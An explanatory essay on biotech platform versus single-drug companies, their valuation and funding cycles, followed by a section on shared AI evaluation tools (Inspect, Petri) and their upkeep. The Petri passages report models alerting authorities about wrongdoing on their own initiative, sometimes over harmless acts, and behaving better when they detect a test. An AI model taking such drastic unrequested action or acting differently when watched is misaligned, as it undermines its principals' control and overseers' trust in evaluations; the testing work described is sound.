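Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, set out why a company with one drug might stop too late. They consider a manager who has the results of a Phase I trial and must decide whether to pay for Phase II. Let *p* be the chance that Phase II succeeds, *X* the expected value of the drug if it does, *I* the cost of the trial, and *A* the amount the company could get for the drug by giving up now. The company should continue only if

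*p·X − I ≥ A*.

Suppose a company's drug would be worth $200 million if its trial succeeded, the trial costs $25 million, and the company could sell the drug today for $5 million. Continuing makes sense if the chance of success is at least 15%, because 15% of $200 million is $30 million, which equals the cost of the trial plus the sale price the company gives up.

The manager also gets something personal from continuing, which Guedj and Scharfstein call a private benefit, *b*. The manager's own rule is then

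*p·X − I + b ≥ A*.

If the benefit is worth $10 million to the manager, the manager needs only a 10% chance of success to go ahead, instead of 15%. At a 12% chance, the manager goes ahead even though shareholders would be $6 million better off selling the drug.

The private benefit can be something other than salary. A manager may have spent years learning about one drug, and that knowledge loses much of its value when the program ends. Knowledge about a particular company also loses much of its value if the company closes. Researchers who have built their careers on one AI safety agenda may face a similar loss. Guedj and Scharfstein also allow *b* to stand for excessive optimism, which needs a different remedy because promising managers another job would not correct their estimate of the drug.

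Fulcrum, a listed American company, shows how much can depend on one drug. In June 2026, after US regulators expressed concern about its sickle cell drug, the company announced that it would consider "strategic alternatives", which usually means a sale or merger. By August it had agreed to a reverse merger with Slate, in which a private company takes over a listed one's place on the stock market (Wu, 2026, *Slate, Fulcrum to combine in reverse merger*).

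A large drug company also has managers who are attached to their projects, but executives above them make the final choice among many drugs and have little reason to favor any one. Guedj and Scharfstein take this argument from the economist Jeremy Stein, who used it to explain why a company that divides money among its own projects can do better than investors who fund each project separately.

Cash makes the problem worse because a manager who already has the money for Phase II doesn't need to persuade anyone that the trial is worth the cost. When a small company has to raise that money, outsiders won't pay for a drug that is clearly a bad bet.

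### What happened to 235 cancer drugs

To test these predictions, Guedj and Scharfstein used cancer drugs that entered Phase I between 1990 and 2002. They chose cancer because its trials report a common measure, the share of patients whose tumors shrink, so they could compare the drugs as well as the companies' decisions. They found the trials in summaries from the annual meetings of the American Society of Clinical Oncology and kept the 235 drugs that belonged to publicly traded companies. They called a company early-stage if its revenue was below $30 million a year and mature otherwise. They divided the early-stage companies by whether they held more or less than $30 million in cash.

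| | Mature | Early-stage, all | Early-stage, less cash | Early-stage, more cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs entering Phase I | 139 | 96 | 55 | 41 |
| Moved to Phase II within two years | 63 (45.3%) | 59 (61.4%) | 28 (50.9%) | 31 (75.6%) |
| Of those, moved to Phase III within three years | 22 (34.9%) | 8 (13.6%) | 7 (25.0%) | 1 (3.2%) |

Early-stage companies moved more of their drugs into Phase II than mature companies did, and those drugs did worse there. Tumors shrank in about 6% of the patients who took them, compared with 12% for mature companies' drugs. Of the drugs that reached Phase II within two years, regulators eventually approved 8.5% of those from early-stage companies and 28.6% of those from mature ones.

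The companies with more cash had the worst record. They took three-quarters of their drugs into Phase II, where tumors shrank in only 4% of patients. Of the 31 drugs that entered Phase II, one moved on to Phase III. Guedj and Scharfstein cite an average Phase II cost of $23.5 million per drug at large companies. At that price, the 31 trials would have cost about $730 million, though small companies may have spent less. Companies with little cash behaved much more like mature ones, as the model predicts.

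Guedj and Scharfstein found no sign that early-stage companies' drugs would be worth more if they succeeded, which could have justified accepting lower odds. The drugs were about as novel as the mature companies' drugs, and allowing for novelty and market size barely changed the results. Those that reached the market averaged $108 million in sales in their third year, compared with $204 million for the mature companies' drugs, although only seven early-stage drugs were launched.

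Another explanation is that large companies have more experience and run better trials. Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira explained a similar pattern this way in an earlier study of drug companies. Guedj and Scharfstein prefer their own explanation because it also accounts for the effect of cash, but both could be true.

Late stopping can't explain all of the figures, either. If early-stage companies had started with equally good drugs and continued with more of them, at least as large a share of their original drugs should have reached Phase III. Only 8 of 96 did, about 8%, compared with 22 of 139, or 16%, at mature companies. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the early-stage companies had worse drugs to begin with, ran worse trials or couldn't afford Phase III. Lack of cash may well have mattered, because an average Phase III program cost $86 million and half of the early-stage companies'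 drugs belonged to firms with about $35 million or less in cash, but it doesn't explain why so few patients' tumors shrank in Phase II.

The tumor data are weaker than they look from the counts in the table. In the trials that began within two years of Phase I, the gap between the two groups was not statistically significant before Guedj and Scharfstein adjusted for other differences. They also couldn't find results for some trials, because the companies had either not finished them or not reported the results.

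The study is indirect evidence about single-asset companies because Guedj and Scharfstein sorted companies by revenue, not by strategy. Their early-stage group probably included platform companies with one drug in trials, and their mature group was mostly very large drug makers. The results therefore compare small companies with large ones. They can't show whether a young platform company stops sooner than a young company with a single drug, which is what someone choosing between the two needs to know.

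### Whether staged funding solves the problem

The study also left out the kind of company that Index was about to create, because its data end three years before De Rubertis's first asset-centric investment and exclude 65 drugs that belonged to private companies. Supporters of the asset-centric model can even cite some of the results in its favor. Companies did worst when they had plenty of cash, and Medicxi releases money slowly so that its companies never have plenty. The larger model, which needed unlimited cash, moved away from this protection.

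Under this model, someone who has other drugs to fund also makes the final decision. A Medicxi partner comparing companies is in much the same position as a senior executive at a large drug maker. In theory, the partner gets no private benefit from continuing a drug, and the promise of a new drug to work on reduces that benefit for the team.

In practice, the outsider may be closely involved with the company. While Index was funding XO1, Grainger was both a partner at Index and XO1's chief scientist and chairman. He called ichorcumab the most exciting drug candidate he had seen in 20 years. He may have been right, and his knowledge clearly helped the company. But if the trials had gone badly, one of the people judging whether to continue would have been among the drug's strongest supporters.

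Venture investors also have reasons to continue. Guedj and Scharfstein note that a company can go public more easily if its drug is in a later trial, and young venture funds especially want early successes to show their backers. Such a fund might pay for a Phase II trial that it expects to fail. Index often earned its return by selling the company, sometimes before the decisive trial, so it had reason to care what a buyer would pay as well as whether the drug would work.

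In the 1990s, early-stage companies' drugs that had a partner moved into Phase II about as often as those that didn't. Of these companies' drugs, 62.5% were part of an alliance with another firm, typically a large drug company that paid for trials in return for rights to the drug. In separate work, Guedj found that large companies were more willing to take a drug into Phase II when developing it with a small company than when developing it alone. A partner with money at stake therefore doesn't guarantee an early stop, and may itself be too willing to continue.

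De Rubertis's own count is the closest thing to a later test. About fifteen years after he began, he compared his single-asset companies with ordinary pipeline companies and put his success rate at 60–65%, which he called much higher. That would be more than double Citeline's 28% for Phase II, but he counted a company as a success if another firm bought it or if its Phase II results were good. XO1, which was bought before it had treated a patient, would therefore count. He also gives no details of the comparison companies, and his firm has an interest in the result.

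Even a reliable success rate would not show whether these companies stop in time, because an investor who chose better drugs would have a high rate without ever stopping one early. A direct test would record when the first bad evidence arrived for each drug and how much the company spent after that. Centessa's record gives a few such dates. About nine months passed between the first liver warning for ZF874 and the decision to drop it. No published study appears to do this for a large number of companies sorted by strategy.

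## How investors value a platform and a single drug

Guedj and Scharfstein's stopping rule takes the value of a successful drug, *X*, as given. Investors have to estimate that value, usually years before the drug has any sales, and work back from it to a price for the company today. They have a standard formula for a single drug, but a platform is harder to price because much of its value lies in drugs that nobody has chosen yet.

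### One drug

The formula gives the drug's risk-adjusted net present value, or rNPV. The investor lists every payment the program will make or receive, multiplies each by the chance of getting that far, and discounts it for the wait:

*rNPV = Σ pₜ × CFₜ ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ*

Here *CFₜ* is the cash flow in year *t* (negative for a cost), *pₜ* is the chance that the program reaches that payment, and *r* is the annual discount rate. Chandra and Mazumdar (2023) argue in *Biotech Asset Valuation Methods* that a valuation method must account for the expense, risk and slowness of drug development. In rNPV, the probabilities account for the risk of failed trials, while the discount rate accounts for the wait and the ordinary risks of investing. An investor who also raises *r* because most drugs fail counts that risk twice.

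Suppose a company is about to start Phase I with a drug that would be worth $2 billion at approval, nine years from now. This example uses invented trial costs, Citeline's success rates, and a 10% discount rate.

| Step | Year | Cash flow | Chance of reaching it | Discount factor | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 0 | −$10 million | 100% | 1.00 | −$10.0 million |
| Phase II | 2 | −$30 million | 47.3% | 0.83 | −$11.7 million |
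| Phase III | 5 | −$120 million | 13.2% | 0.62 | −$9.9 million |
| Approval | 9 | +$2,000 million | 6.7% | 0.42 | +$56.7 million |
| rNPV | | | | | +$25.1 million |

So the drug is worth about $25 million today. If it passes Phase I, the same calculation two years from now gives $90 million, and if it passes Phase II, it gives $570 million. The second jump is larger because the drug was most likely to fail in Phase II.

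The calculated value depends heavily on the inputs. A one-year delay in approval cuts the starting value to $20 million, but changing the success rates has a much bigger effect. *Valuation and Returns of Drug Development Companies* (Michaeli, Yagmur and colleagues, 2022) uses rates from a study that traced each drug's path through the trials: 75.8% for Phase I, 55.6% for Phase II and 67.7% from Phase III to approval. Together, these give a 28.5% chance of approval, which makes the drug in the table worth $182 million. A buyer and a seller could both apply the formula correctly, using different published success rates, and reach values that differ by a factor of seven.

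The formula also assumes that the company stops developing a drug when a trial fails, so each later cost is weighted by the probability that the program reaches that stage. If managers keep developing weak drugs, as Guedj and Scharfstein's model predicts, the company is worth less than its rNPV.

### A platform as options on later drugs

A platform company has a lead program, which an investor can value in the same way. It also has the chance to develop more drugs if the technology turns out to work. That chance is a real option, meaning the right, without the duty, to make a later investment once more is known. For someone deciding whether to build the platform:

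*platform value = rNPV of the lead program + value of the options on later programs − cost of the platform*

An investor who arrives after the company has built the platform should subtract only the platform's future costs, not the money already spent on it.

A simple example without discounting shows what the options add. A platform costs $100 million. Each program costs another $30 million, has a 20% chance of success and pays $250 million if it succeeds. A program is therefore worth 0.2 × $250 million − $30 million, or $20 million, and the company needs five of them to recover the cost of the platform.

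Now suppose the programs depend on a shared technology that has a 50% chance of working. If it works, each program has a 40% chance of success. If it doesn't, they all fail. Each program's overall chance of success is still 20%, so the first one is still worth $20 million. But the company also learns from the first program whether the technology works, even if that drug fails. It can then drop the later programs if the technology doesn't work. If the technology does work, each later program is worth 0.4 × $250 million − $30 million, or $70 million. Before the first program starts, each later program is therefore worth half that, or $35 million.

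The extra $15 million per later program comes entirely from saved costs, because half the time the company avoids spending $30 million on a drug that could not have worked. The options reduce the number of programs needed from five to four.

| Programs | Net value if the company learns nothing | Net value if the first program tests the technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$80 million | −$80 million |
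| 2 | −$60 million | −$45 million |
| 3 | −$40 million | −$10 million |
| 4 | −$20 million | +$25 million |
| 5 | $0 | +$60 million |

These figures are averages. With four programs, the company still has a 50% chance of losing the $130 million it spends on the platform and the first program.

The result doesn't hold if the technology suits only three diseases worth treating. The company then loses $10 million on average, however well it manages its options. With only one program, the average loss is $80 million. That case is close to the one Harding describes, where a valuation above $200 million depends on a single drug.

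Delay can also make the platform a losing investment. The options have value only if the company waits for the first result before paying for more programs, and Michaeli and colleagues put the combined length of Phases I and II at four years. If the three later programs start four years late and the investor discounts them at 10% a year, their combined value falls from $105 million to $72 million. Adding $20 million for the first program gives $92 million, which is less than the platform's cost. The company could start its second and third programs early, but it would then be paying for them without knowing whether the technology works, so they would be worth $20 million each instead of $35 million. The fourth program would still start four years late, which cuts its value to about $24 million. The four together would be worth about $84 million, which is also less than the platform's cost.

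The example also assumes that the first trial shows clearly whether the technology works, which real trials often don't. The failure of Moderna's cytomegalovirus vaccine did not mean that mRNA vaccines don't work. Suppose the company in the example learns only that its first drug failed, and not why. The chance that the technology works falls from 50% to 37.5%, and the next program's chance of success falls from 20% to 15%. That program is still worth $7.5 million, so the company goes ahead with it. Because it would also have gone ahead after a success, the first result adds nothing to the value of the second program, which before the first trial is again worth $20 million.

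An investor pricing a platform should therefore ask how many good uses the technology has, and how soon and how clearly the first program will show whether the technology works. A cheap early experiment that tests the technology directly may be worth more than a promising lead drug whose failure would be hard to interpret.

### What buyers have paid

Michaeli and colleagues collected data on 311 acquisitions of American and European drug developers between 2005 and 2020, and had prices for 300. They left out deals worth $10 million or less and companies with ten or more drugs. The table gives the average price in 2020 dollars by the stage of the company's lead drug. The last column is the price rise to the next stage multiplied by the chance of getting there.

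| Lead drug's stage | Average price | 95% confidence interval | Chance of reaching the next stage | Expected multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | $88 million | $57–119 million | 32.0% | 1.5 |
| Phase I | $399 million | $211–498 million | 75.8% | 1.4 |
| Phase II | $734 million | $436–930 million | 55.6% | 1.3 |
| Phase III | $1,656 million | $996–2,527 million | 67.7% | 1.0 |
| Approved | $2,496 million | $1,582–3,355 million | | |

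Prices rise 28-fold from the preclinical stage to approval, but most of the increase compensates for the drugs that fail along the way. Michaeli and colleagues estimate that an investor who held on throughout would have made 2.6 times the original stake, or 15% a year. Nearly all the expected gain comes before Phase III. From Phase III to approval, the average price rises by half, but a third of the drugs fail, so the expected gain is about 2% over two and a half years. A late-stage drug may be a safer investment, but on these figures its price already reflects the lower risk.

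Those returns are too high because the calculation doesn't subtract the cost of the trials. The prices are also inflated, because they include every milestone payment in full, as if each drug had met all its targets, and cover only companies that found a buyer. That helps to explain why the average price in Phase I is so far above the $25 million in the rNPV example. The averages are also rough. At one point Michaeli and colleagues use $354 million for Phase I and $683 million for Phase II, a little below the figures in their own table.

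The study compares companies whose lead drug is in development for several diseases with companies whose lead drug is in development for one. This is the closest it comes to separating platform companies from single-asset ones. In Phase I, buyers paid an average of $594 million for companies with a multi-disease drug and $230 million for those with a single-disease drug. In Phase II, the averages were $1,058 million and $522 million. This fits the idea that buyers pay for options, since a drug with several possible uses gives its owner several chances to succeed. However, companies are more likely to try a drug in many diseases if it already looks good, so part of the gap may reflect better drugs.

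Scarlett (2025), in *Navigating biotech investment cycles*, compared acquisitions of platform and asset companies between 2010 and 2023 and found that the two kinds sold for similar amounts. Among listed companies, buyers acquired 38 asset companies and 13 platform companies, at an average of about $2 billion for each group. Among private companies, 106 asset deals averaged about $525 million and 49 platform deals averaged about $440 million. The article is a signed guest commentary in the trade publication BioCentury, though people sometimes cite it as BioCentury's own finding. Scarlett is a venture capitalist who has invested in both kinds of company, and used data from BioCentury and the consulting firm LEK.

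The similar averages are weak evidence that the two strategies are equally good. An average over 13 deals can depend on one or two large ones, and Scarlett doesn't show how widely the prices varied. The comparison also leaves out every company that closed without a sale. Scarlett says platforms normally attract two to three times as much venture funding as assets, yet they made up only 62 of the 206 acquisitions, or 30%. If sale prices were similar, this suggests investors did worse on platforms, but some platform companies may have been counted as asset companies because their lead drug did well before the sale. Scarlett also treats platforms as early-stage investments and assets as late-stage ones, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a company's strategy from that of its age.

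Even a reliable comparison of prices would leave out how much the investors had put in. Booth's *Fighting gravity*, an older analysis of more than 270 biotech companies formed between 1996 and 2003, found that about half lost money for their investors and 12–15% returned more than five times the investment. Most successful sales at the time brought $200 million to $500 million, so the companies that had raised the least usually gave the best returns. A company that sells for $440 million after raising $150 million returns about three times its investors' money, while one that sells for $525 million after raising $25 million returns 21 times. This favors single-asset companies that raise little and sell early, like XO1, but not those that have paid for their own Phase III trials.

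A sale price also reflects only what the buyer expected. In October 2025, Novartis agreed to pay $12 billion for Avidity, which attaches strands of genetic material to antibodies that carry them to muscle. A year later Novartis wrote off part of the deal (BioPharma Dive, 2026), but a table of exits still counts Avidity at the full price.

### Why investors keep changing their minds

Booth's history on LifeSciVC describes three periods since 1999 in which investors turned away from platforms, each time after money became scarce. The first followed the genomics bubble. From 2002 to 2005, many investors preferred "spec pharma," the industry's name for new versions of old drugs, new uses for them, or drugs already on sale in another country. Prestwick, one of Atlas Venture's companies, brought an old European drug for Huntington's disease to the United States. *Back in Fashion*, by Micklus and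 Longman, similarly describes platform companies dropping out of sight after the genomics boom and returning a few years later presented as product companies ("in product costume").

Investors regained their appetite for risk after 2005, but lost it again in the financial crisis. Almost all the biotech companies that went public in 2010 and 2011 had drugs that were on sale, in late trials, or variations on existing drugs. Nimbus, which Atlas helped found in 2009 to design drugs by computer, took two years to raise a small first round from the venture arms of two corporations.

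Biotech then boomed from 2013 to 2021. Interest rates were low, a change in American law had made it easier for small companies to go public, and large drug companies wanted outside research. Investors backed gene editing, engineered immune cells and other new technologies. Near the peak they were starting companies at three or four times the usual rate of 60 to 80 a quarter. Some of the most heavily funded platforms, such as Tome, collapsed almost as soon as they appeared. Biotech shares fell from February 2021 until June 2022, and investors went back to late-stage drugs.

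Scarlett's funding figures follow the same pattern. Platform companies received about half as much venture money as asset companies in 2010–13, three times as much by 2016, four times as much in 2020–22 and twice as much in 2023–24. The law firm Fenwick (2026) writes that companies founded in the early 2020s to build platforms found, sometimes abruptly, that they needed a pipeline of drugs to raise their next round.

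These swings are partly fashion, but they also partly follow from the rNPV formula. When money is scarce, investors demand a higher return, so they use a higher discount rate. Raising the rate from 10% to 15% cuts the present value of a payment due in three years by about 12%. For a payment due in 14 years, which is how long Compound estimates a new type of drug takes to get its first approval, the cut is 46%. A perfectly rational investor would therefore lose interest in platforms faster than in late-stage drugs as rates rose, and regain it faster as they fell.

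Booth argues that early investors should mostly ignore the cycle, because a company founded today will at best have a drug in late trials in ten years, when tastes may have changed again. His examples are Alnylam, founded in 2002, and Moderna, founded in 2010, both years when platforms were out of favor. The argument about timing is sound, but both companies survived, and Booth doesn't count the platforms from the same years that failed. His firm also makes part of its money by founding platform companies, so it would benefit if other investors returned to them.

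### The market in 2026

By 2026 money was plentiful again. The XBI, a widely followed index of biotech shares, rose from $64 about three years earlier to almost $170 in August, slightly above its early-2021 level (BioPharma Dive, *This week in charts*, 2026). By early October it had fallen back, and Wu (2026) examined why in another *This week in charts*. Platforms have so far not recovered as strongly as assets, as they should have if the pattern Booth describes were automatic.

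Acquisitions recovered first. J.P. Morgan counted 80 in the first half of the year, worth $96 billion upfront, and *Biotech's coming of age* (Senior, 2026) lists 14 worth more than $1 billion upfront between January and early May. Most of the 80 were for companies with drugs on sale or in mid- to late-stage trials. One reason large drug companies want such drugs now is that products with more than $200 billion in revenue are due to lose patent protection between 2025 and 2030, and a new platform could not replace that revenue in time.

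| Most advanced drug at signing | Acquisitions | Total paid upfront |
|---|---|---|
| On sale | 5 | $24.7 billion |
| Phase III | 1 | $6.7 billion |
| Phase II | 4 | $11.7 billion |
| Phase I, or Phases I and II combined | 4 | $14.8 billion |
| Not yet in trials | 0 | $0 |

Buyers were willing to pay a lot for early drugs as long as some other risk was low. Merck paid $6.7 billion for Terns, whose leukemia drug was still in early trials but acted on a well-known target. Eli Lilly paid $3.25 billion for Kelonia, which had one drug in Phase I but is closer to a platform company. Kelonia delivers genetic instructions into the body that make a patient's immune cells kill cancer, so doctors don't have to remove the cells and engineer them in a laboratory. Buyers occasionally acquire companies that have not begun trials. In 2025 Bristol Myers Squibb paid $1.5 billion for one of these, Orbital,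 which was working on a method similar to Kelonia's.

Venture capitalists also favored companies that already had a drug in human trials. The firms that BioPharma Dive (2026) tracks invested more than $9.1 billion in the first half of the year, the most in any first half since 2022, and about two-thirds of their rounds went to such companies. Across the industry, startups raised fewer seed and series A rounds, the earliest kinds, than in any first half in a decade, according to BioCentury's *Seed and series A financing lagged biotech's broader recovery in 1H26* (2026). The money in those rounds fell 15% from a year earlier, while total venture funding rose 22%. Scarlett had expected platform funding to return fully to its usual share by late 2025 or early 2026. The 2026 figures don't separate platforms from assets, but if platforms are mostly early-stage companies, as Scarlett assumes, the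 forecast was wrong or at least too early.

Part of the reason may be that many new Western companies now license a drug from a Chinese developer instead of discovering one. Chinese companies supplied nearly half the value of the industry's licensing deals in 2025 and could supply two-thirds in 2026, according to figures from the data company Evaluate that Senior cites. These deals change the value of a platform because investors can compare the cost of discovering a drug with the price of licensing one. In the earlier example, a $100 million platform that yields four programs costs $25 million per program before any trials. If the company could license equally good drugs for $15 million each, it would do better to license them than to build the platform, even though the platform makes money on average.

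Both kinds of company were able to hold initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public, but the market had weakened by autumn. Twenty drug developers had gone public by late August, compared with 11 in all of 2025, and all but four were trading at least 20% above their debut price. By mid-October, 26 had gone public, raising a total of $8.19 billion, but offerings were getting smaller and many of the new shares had fallen below their offer price, as Babu (2026) reports in *Milestone Monday*. Seven biopharma companies listed in October. By November 10, only two of them were showing a gain, according to Institutional Investor's *It’s Biopharma or Bust for the IPO Market*, and both were built on a technology. Lycia, which makes drugs that destroy disease-causing proteins outside cells, was up 70%, and City Therapeutics, which works on RNA interference, was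 up about 2%. Two companies are too few to show that investors' preferences had changed, and Lycia already had drugs in trials, but investors had clearly not ruled out platforms.

AI drug-discovery companies are the newest platforms, and investors have treated them very differently in private and public markets. Isomorphic Labs raised $2.1 billion privately in the first half of 2026, nearly a quarter of the venture money BioPharma Dive counted. The public offerings were smaller. Iambic, which told regulators its approach could "disrupt legacy drug discovery paradigms," raised $150 million in its IPO (Wu, 2026, *Iambic, an AI drug discovery specialist, banks $150M in an IPO*).

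Generate Biomedicines, which designs proteins with AI, raised $400 million in its IPO in February. Renaissance Capital's *Asthma-focused AI biotech Generate Biomedicines sets terms for $400 million IPO* (2026) identified the company to investors by its lead program, an asthma drug in Phase III. The shares fell 21% on the first day, which valued the company at $1.6 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Flagship-Backed Generate Falls 21% After $400 Million US IPO* (2026). That is about the average price buyers paid for a company with a Phase III drug in Michaeli and colleagues' sample, and Generate's valuation includes the $400 million in new cash. One company's share price isn't conclusive, since investors may have thought poorly of the asthma drug. But the valuation suggests they didn't put a high value on the drugs Generate has yet to design.

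Generate's lead drug is an antibody similar to Tezspire, an asthma treatment already on sale. In November, Windward, a Swiss company with a potential competitor to Tezspire, went public. It had licensed its lung drugs from China, and it raised $175 million from the public and another $50 million from Sanofi (Wu, 2026, *Windward prices $175M IPO to advance China-licensed lung drugs*). If both antibodies reach patients, doctors will choose between them on how well they work and what they cost, regardless of whether the company designed its drug with AI or bought the rights. Generate's investors will benefit from having paid for a platform only if its next drugs are better than those Windward could license, or cheaper to obtain.

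## How shared safety tools are built, used and paid for

Investors in a drug platform own part of whatever it produces. A shared safety tool is usually free, so somebody has to maintain it without income from its users. Two of the best-known are Inspect and Petri, which researchers use to test AI models.

### One evaluation in Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released Inspect in May 2024. An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts: a dataset of questions, one or more "solvers" that get an answer from the model, and a scorer that marks the answer. UK AISI's online manual, *Inspect*, explains these parts with an example based on the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to check whether a child understands that other people can hold false beliefs.

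Each question in the dataset comes with a target, which is either the right answer or guidance for marking. In one question, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry, and the model has to say where Hannah will look for it. The target is "pantry", since she moved it herself, though it would have been "bucket" if the question were about Noah.

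The example runs three solvers in order. The first asks the model to reason step by step, the second sends it the question and collects the answer, and the third has the model criticize and revise its answer. The answer may run to a paragraph, so the scorer uses a model to judge whether it matches the target. Inspect then logs the whole run, and the researcher can open any question to read the model's answer and its score. The researcher can run the same test on another company's model by changing one setting.

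This test needs no sandbox (an isolated computing environment) because the model only produces text. Many safety evaluations instead test agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line. Cybench, for example, gives an agent hacking exercises. Inspect can run the agent's commands in a sandbox so that they don't affect the researcher's machine.

Often the researcher doesn't have to write the test either. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, offers more than 200 evaluations, many of them converted from code published with other researchers' papers. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) describe how they ran the collection for its first eight months. Groups of five to ten volunteer engineers spent five weeks converting tests under one manager. They then ran leading models on the new versions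 and investigated any score that differed from the original by more than 5%. Such differences were fairly common because researchers often don't publish the exact settings they used. Full runs were also expensive, so volunteers often checked only a sample of the questions, which can miss rare faults.

### One audit in Petri

In October 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released Petri, a tool that automates most of the work of testing how a model behaves in a complicated situation. A researcher would normally have to build the situation, run the model in it and read the results. With Petri, the researcher describes the situation in a short "seed instruction". An auditor model then runs the test on a target model, and a judge model scores the conversation.

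In one set of tests, Anthropic looked at when a model would disclose an organization's wrongdoing without being asked. The target worked as an agent in a fictional organization and had a routine task, such as summarizing documents for a meeting. A large set of files contained evidence of the wrongdoing. The target's tools weren't real, so when it opened a file or sent an email, the auditor made up the result. The auditor could also rewind the conversation and try a different approach.

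The judge then read the transcript and scored the target's behavior. In the current version, the judge can score 38 kinds of behavior from 1 to 10 and must cite the messages that support each score, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

Anthropic repeated the whistleblowing test, changing one feature at a time. In the original version, Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about 0.25. Removing the instructions that gave the model freedom to act on its own cut GPT-5's score to below 0.05 and lowered the other models' scores too. Models were less likely to report wrongdoing if the organization's leaders weren't involved in it. Some models tried to report harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean, which suggests that they were partly following a familiar story.

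The first release came with results for 14 models and 111 seed instructions. Anthropic called the results very provisional, because 111 situations leave out many others and today's models are imperfect auditors. Running the tests costs money, though much less than a drug trial. The current version has more than 170 seeds, and each conversation can last 30 turns, so a full run can involve over 5,000 turns. It usually takes a few hours.

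A harder problem is that the target may notice it is being tested and behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) revised the seeds to be more realistic and added a filter that sends implausible auditor messages back for rewriting. Together, these changes cut signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. Several models also took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, probably because the more realistic tests made the temptation harder to notice. A better score may therefore mean only that a model missed the chance to behave badly.

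### Why organizations switch to a shared tool

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, had already run tens of thousands of test samples on its own evaluation software when it tried Inspect. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* lists the drawbacks Apollo expected from switching. It would have less control over the design, and new features might take longer because another organization would set the priorities. A general tool would also be more complicated than one Apollo had built for itself, and moving its existing tests could take weeks.

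After a three-month trial, Apollo switched anyway. It expected Inspect's developers to add features that would take Apollo months to build, such as secure sandboxes for agents. It also wanted to share tests with other groups without the painful work of converting them for each partner. Apollo valued the support from Inspect's developers, who often answered complex questions within hours, and trusted them to maintain the software for at least a few years. Without that trust, Apollo would have had good reason to keep its own software.

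METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, contributes code to Inspect and has built its evaluation platform on it. Other organizations have added extensions, and UK AISI's list of these includes a transcript-analysis tool from the nonprofit Transluce and a service from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. When Inspect Evals launched in November 2024, UK AISI counted more than 50 contributors to Inspect. In 2026, UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* put the number at more than 240.

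Inspect covers only part of what evaluators need. UK AISI says they also need secure places to run untrusted code, ways to track their use of other companies' models, and enough computing power to host models themselves. Every team that attempted serious evaluations had been building much of this from scratch, so UK AISI also published its methods and some of its code.

### Why Anthropic gave Petri away

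In Anthropic's first Petri results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Anthropic designed the test and made the winning model, so a competitor or a regulator would have reason to doubt the result, though it may well be right.

In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools. Meridian now also helps develop Inspect, which JJ Allaire, one of its founders, created at UK AISI. Anthropic said the move would keep Petri independent of any AI company, so that others would see its results as neutral and credible. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, points out that Anthropic gave up direct control of a tool it uses to assess its own models.

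A drug company would have little reason to give its platform away, because the platform is valuable to shareholders only while the company controls who uses it. Anthropic has more to gain from other people trusting the tests, and it can keep using Petri after giving it away.

A neutral owner doesn't by itself make the tests neutral. Meridian's version is based on Anthropic's work, and the examples in its manual use Claude models as both auditor and judge. Users can choose other models and write their own seeds, and Anthropic's January 2026 results already used auditors from two companies and judges from three. But as Mitchell notes, the results depend on which situations the test includes and how it scores them. The transfer will matter most if outsiders use it to change those situations and the scoring.

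### Shared computing

Some researchers have the software they need but can't afford to run it on large models. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, offers them free use of a cluster of 256 Nvidia A100 chips, with staff to help. Researchers have used it for dozens of papers, including one on bypassing GPT-4's safeguards and one on detecting when a language model is lying. Another paper proposes better ways to find malware on Android phones, which is useful but only distantly related to preventing an AI catastrophe.

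Computing is harder to share than software. Another person can download Inspect with almost no effect on other users, whereas only one project can use a given hour on a chip. The 256 chips can supply at most about 2.2 million chip-hours a year, so somebody has to decide who gets them.

By September 2025, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was accepting new outside users of its computing cluster only if they had an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. This saves CAIS from judging every proposal itself and reserves the chips for people whose work a funder has already checked. But researchers who can't persuade Schmidt Sciences to fund an unusual idea can't use the cluster to show that it works, so the cluster does less to support neglected research than "free computing" might suggest. CAIS was still featuring the cluster on its website in November 2026.

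### Why users don't pay for upkeep

Suppose a tool is free to use, costs $300,000 a year to maintain, and saves each of ten organizations $100,000 a year. Together they save $1 million, so the maintenance is worth paying for. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $30,000 and come out $70,000 ahead. But each would do even better if the other nine paid. None saves enough to justify covering the whole cost alone, so unless they can agree to share it, the tool may go without maintenance.

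Inspect is close to what economists call a public good, something one person can use without leaving less for others and that is hard to keep from people who don't pay. UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026) lists Inspect under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, copy, change or sell the software without paying.

A public good gets built if one user values it enough to pay for it alone. If one of the ten organizations saved $400,000 a year by using the tool, it would pay for the upkeep itself and the other nine would benefit for free. Inspect and Petri began roughly this way, since UK AISI needed Inspect for its own testing and Anthropic needed Petri for its own. This works well as long as the paying organization needs much the same things as the others, but that organization will tend to spend too little on work that mainly helps them.

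A drug platform avoids much of this problem because its owner can refuse to work for free. Adimab also learns from its fees which work its partners value most. The developers of Inspect could charge for support or custom work, but charging for the tool itself would drive some users away. Apollo argued that Inspect becomes more useful to each group as more groups adopt it, so losing users would make it less useful even to those willing to pay.

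### Inspect Evals in September 2025

The sums can be small, as with Inspect Evals. UK AISI created this collection of evaluations with Arcadia Impact, a London organization, and Canada's Vector Institute, and began paying Arcadia to maintain it in January 2025. By September the collection had more than 90 evaluations, and its users included UK AISI, METR, the research institute RAND and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

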